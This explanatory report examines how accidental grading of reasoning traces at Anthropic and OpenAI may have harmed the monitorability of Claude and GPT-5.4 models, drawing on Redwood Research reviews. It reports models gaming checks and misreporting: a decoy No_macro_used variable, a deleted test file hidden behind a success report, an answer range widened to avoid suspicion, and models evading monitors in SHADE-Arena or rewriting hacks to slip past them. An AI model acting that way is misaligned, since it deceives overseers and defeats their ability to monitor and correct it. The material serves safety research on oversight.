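| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | Not given |

The April error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood applies the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic gives it only for Mythos Preview. Either way, the figure of under 0.01% for Opus 4.6 left out a second error that Anthropic had not yet reported.

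The last row comes from a summary on the investment site Webull of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. New controls are supposed to bring the share below 0.1%. Anthropic also argues in the report that the risk from misaligned models is low partly because they are bad at acting covertly, which includes keeping plans out of their traces. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is probably true for now, but points out that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if it were false.

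A grader that can see a trace doesn't necessarily respond to it. What matters is whether the reward R changes when the trace changes and the action stays the same:

pressure on the trace = R(trace, action) − R(other trace, same action)

If a program only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total, this difference is zero, so exposing the trace to the program has no effect. In some of Anthropic's episodes, however, the reward came from a preference model, which scores responses according to learned preferences. A preference model might give a lower score if the trace includes "I'll make up this figure", even if the finished spreadsheet looks perfect. Anthropic accepts that the error would have applied some supervision to traces, but does not report which kinds of reasoning gained or lost reward.

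Redwood suggests measuring the difference directly, by altering the traces in a sample of episodes and running the reward function again. It also suggests that somebody could have caught the 8% error by inspecting the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes. If a share p of episodes has the error, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

The chance of detecting the error is over 99.9% for p = 8% and about 94% for 2.7%, but only about 10% for 0.1% and 1% for 0.01%. An inspection of this size would have found the large errors, but would usually miss one at the level Anthropic is now aiming for. The calculation assumes that the inspector knows to look for traces. Redwood describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as wild speculation.

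### Signs of an effect in Claude

Anthropic does not know whether the 8% error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but it thinks the error plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

The most suggestive figures come from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic has reported no exposure, revealed the side task in 74% of its traces, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. When the monitor could read the traces, Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected 18% of the time, significantly more often than earlier models. With a scratchpad that the monitor couldn't see, it succeeded 46% of the time, about the same as Opus 4.5. With thinking switched off, it succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.5.

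Opus 4.6 therefore improved only where a monitor was reading its trace. One would expect this if grading had taught it to leave things out of the trace without making it better at the side tasks. But Opus 4.6 is a newer model, and it may just be better at following an instruction to keep quiet.

Other results give mixed evidence on whether exposure makes a model secretive. Anthropic gave several models a password and told them never to reveal it, even in their reasoning, while another model tried to extract it over long conversations. Opus 4.6 kept the secret best. Mythos Preview did about as badly as Opus 4.5, despite the exposure. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected even with a long trace, but only about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models.

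Anthropic also checked whether the traces contained a hidden code. For Opus 4.6, it trained one copy of the base model on the original traces from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and another on paraphrases of those traces. Paraphrasing would have erased most information hidden in the choice of words. The two copies did about equally well on competition problems, and a similar test on Mythos Preview gave the same result. This is good evidence against a hidden code in mathematics. The tests can't detect reasoning that the model left out of its traces, because the paraphrases would leave it out too.

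Claude's traces would have been under some pressure even without the errors. Anthropic starts training each new model partly on transcripts from earlier ones, and this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the transcripts were also filtered by systems that had access to the traces, so the new model may have imitated traces selected for looking good. Mythos Preview's visible answers also sometimes contain text that resembles its private thinking. Rewarding pleasant answers could therefore make the private thinking more pleasant too, which would be a form of the spillover that researchers have produced on purpose.

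Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. He thinks the unclear boundary between thinking and answers is a bigger cause than the accidents.

### How OpenAI looked for damage

OpenAI found its own lapse by building a system that detects training on traces and running it on past training. This account follows Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (May 2026). Language models that scored transcripts also received the traces of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The grader involved scored 1.5% of the samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though Redwood found it unclear whether this meant 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or of one part of it. Redwood does not report what the graders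 rewarded or penalised.

OpenAI first tested whether seeing the traces had changed the graders' scores. It compared a grader that could see the traces with one that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the traces and whose instructions differed slightly. Any effect of seeing the traces was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the grader's instructions.

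OpenAI then measured monitorability during the affected stages of training with g-mean², the same measure as in the experiments with flawed task rewards, and the score stayed fairly constant. It has released code for the measure. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI ran separate experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a model's traces. Reinforcement learning in various amounts did not change several properties of the traces, such as how confident they sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability.

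### What Redwood accepted and doubted

Redwood mostly agreed. It judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have added about deploying these models. In a hypothetical case where the news alone raised someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 6%, the evidence would bring it back down to 2%. The 80% is not the probability that the traces are undamaged.

The evidence was worth that much because a large, obvious effect had been plausible, and OpenAI's measurements ruled it out. Redwood is still unsure about effects that those measurements would miss. In its main example, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowers the score only for those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal and change nothing else. The graders would still agree nearly all the time, and g-mean² would stay the same, because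 the tests behind it do not depend on such rare remarks.

In this example the penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all samples. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently a slip.) Whether so little training could matter depends on the size of the whole run. Redwood's reasoning amounts to

total pressure ≈ N × f × d

where N is the amount of training, f is the share in which the grader saw the trace, and d is how much the trace affected the score, relative to the overall variation in scores. The estimate assumes that a weak signal changes the model in proportion to its strength, as one would expect from a simple policy gradient with small updates.

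For GPT-5.4 Thinking, f is 1.5%. Redwood guesses that graders without the traces might disagree with each other 3% of the time, in which case OpenAI's comparison could miss an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the traces. If d is 1% and N is ten trillion tokens (a guess, since OpenAI treats the real number as a commercial secret), the result is 1.5 billion tokens of training in which the trace fully determined the score. Redwood thinks this is plausibly more reinforcement learning than was used in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines.

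OpenAI's separate experiments partly answer this, because they applied pressure to more samples than the real accidents did. Redwood found them compelling for the properties OpenAI measured. But a model might stop making rare, alarming remarks much sooner than it changes its general tone, and nobody has reported an experiment on that.

Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress such remarks. Even if they had, it expected a monitor to still catch most harmful actions, because the models would probably still write out what they were doing. Developers would lose evidence about the models' goals, and this loss could also mislead the developers of later models trained on their output. The suppression would have changed the models' account of their reasoning without changing most of their decisions.

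How convincing this evidence is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. Its staff told Redwood that the scenario with rare remarks was unlikely, but could not share their reasons. They also added important missing information to their post after Redwood asked for it. Redwood considers the evidence reasonable if the undisclosed details are assumed to be favourable, but not at all convincing if OpenAI is assumed to have chosen what to report to reassure readers. Redwood also thinks that spillover from graded answers and habits inherited from earlier models' traces may well have affected monitorability more than the accidental grading did.

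### Thoughts about graders that the trace left out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes rare training episodes that seem to show the damage people feared. In these episodes, the model's hidden states seemed to contain reasoning about being graded that appeared nowhere in its text.

Anthropic found this with an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of Mythos Preview that it trained to summarise the hidden state at a single token in ordinary language. With a probe, by contrast, researchers can only test for something they chose in advance, such as whether the model will call a tool.

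In one episode, the instructions prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model wrote a script with macros anyway, and at the top it set a variable called No_macro_used to True and never used it. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the verbalizer described the tokens of that line as a "compliance marker" and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

In the other, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning in its text that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. According to the verbalizer, about 10% of the tokens involved thoughts about a grader, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

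Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details, and trusts them more when they mention the same idea at many tokens, as happened with the deleted test. Repetition helps against random errors, but not against a consistent one. Anyone who saw a script that used macros but declared No_macro_used=True would guess that the author wanted to fool a checker. The verbalizer, itself a language model, may have produced the same explanation from a hidden state that represented only the script and the rule against macros. In the episode with the tests, the system prompt stated that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so some representation of grading would be unsurprising even if the model was only representing its instructions.

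Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. As the model deleted the test file, a feature for knowingly breaking rules became active, but Anthropic found no feature for thoughts about graders. It suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. Even if that is right, the verbalizer is the only evidence for the most important part of the claim, that the model had thoughts about graders.

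Anthropic did not test whether the unwritten thoughts affected what the model did, but a related experiment suggests they could have. When Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from representations of being tested or monitored, misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model helped people with harmful requests more often. Deception and power-seeking changed little. The experiment used simulated conversations, not these two training episodes.

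Nothing published connects the two episodes to the grading error. The macro episode resembles the affected tasks, since the verbalizer's descriptions mention an office file format and a graphical interface that the model had avoided. The test episode was a programming task, which is not on Anthropic's list of affected tasks. Two episodes would be too few to establish a link, and a model can leave thoughts unwritten for other reasons. For example, better pretraining gives a model more capacity for unwritten reasoning.

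In another case, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to look up, and submitted it. The model then widened the margin of error around the answer to avoid suspicion, and wrote openly that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight". The grading error may have had some effect by then, but it had not stopped the model from writing down a plan to deceive.

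### What a fair comparison would need

The accidents look like natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who gets a treatment. Researchers often analyse these by comparing changes:

effect = (change in exposed tasks) − (change in unexposed tasks)

Suppose the share of traces mentioning the grader fell during training from 10% to 4% in office tasks, and from 10% to 8% in programming tasks that had no error (these figures are invented). The estimated effect would be the difference between the two falls, a drop of four percentage points. Anthropic could make this calculation from its training records, and could run the verbalizer on both groups to see whether the unwritten thoughts persisted as the written ones disappeared.

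The estimate would still be uncertain, because the errors affected particular kinds of task rather than a random selection. Reasoning in office work might have changed differently from reasoning in programming even without the errors. The same weights also handle both, so if the model learned not to mention graders in office work, it might stop mentioning them in programming too. The subtraction would then remove part of the effect it was supposed to measure.

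Comparing whole models avoids that problem, but it requires a second model trained the same way except for the exposure. OpenAI's second run of GPT-5.4 Instant comes closest. For Claude, fixing the error and training again would not produce such a model if the new run still began with transcripts from earlier models whose reasoning traces had been under training pressure.

The share of exposed episodes is also a poor measure of how much pressure the grading put on the model's reasoning. Anthropic's 8% may include many episodes in which the grader was a program that didn't use the trace, while the error that affected under 0.01% came mostly late in training and involved sensitive topics, where a grader might have had more to react to. The number of times a model gets feedback also matters. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacking so that a monitor would be less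 likely to flag them. None of the hacks dropped below the threshold for a severe issue after one attempt, but about 40% did when the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning.

Comparing only monitorability would not settle how the model decides, even if researchers had a perfect twin to compare it with. Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 100 runs, and a monitor catches 9 of those and clears 81 of the 90 honest ones. The g-mean² is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the model later cheats in 40 runs, and the monitor catches 36 and clears 54 of the other 60, the score is still 0.81. The score stays the same even though the model cheats four times as often, because it measures only how well the trace reveals what the model did.

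Grading could change a model's decisions by changing the reasoning traces that lead to them. Anthropic took transcripts in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked, cut them off just before the action and let the model continue. The model was generally less likely to take the destructive action if it first deliberated in its thinking. Steering it towards calm, positive emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. A grader that rewarded brief, confident traces might therefore make a model more reckless even if its traces remained accurate about its reasoning. To detect that, OpenAI would have to compare what the two versions of GPT-5.4 Instant do on the same tasks, as well as how well a monitor can read their traces.
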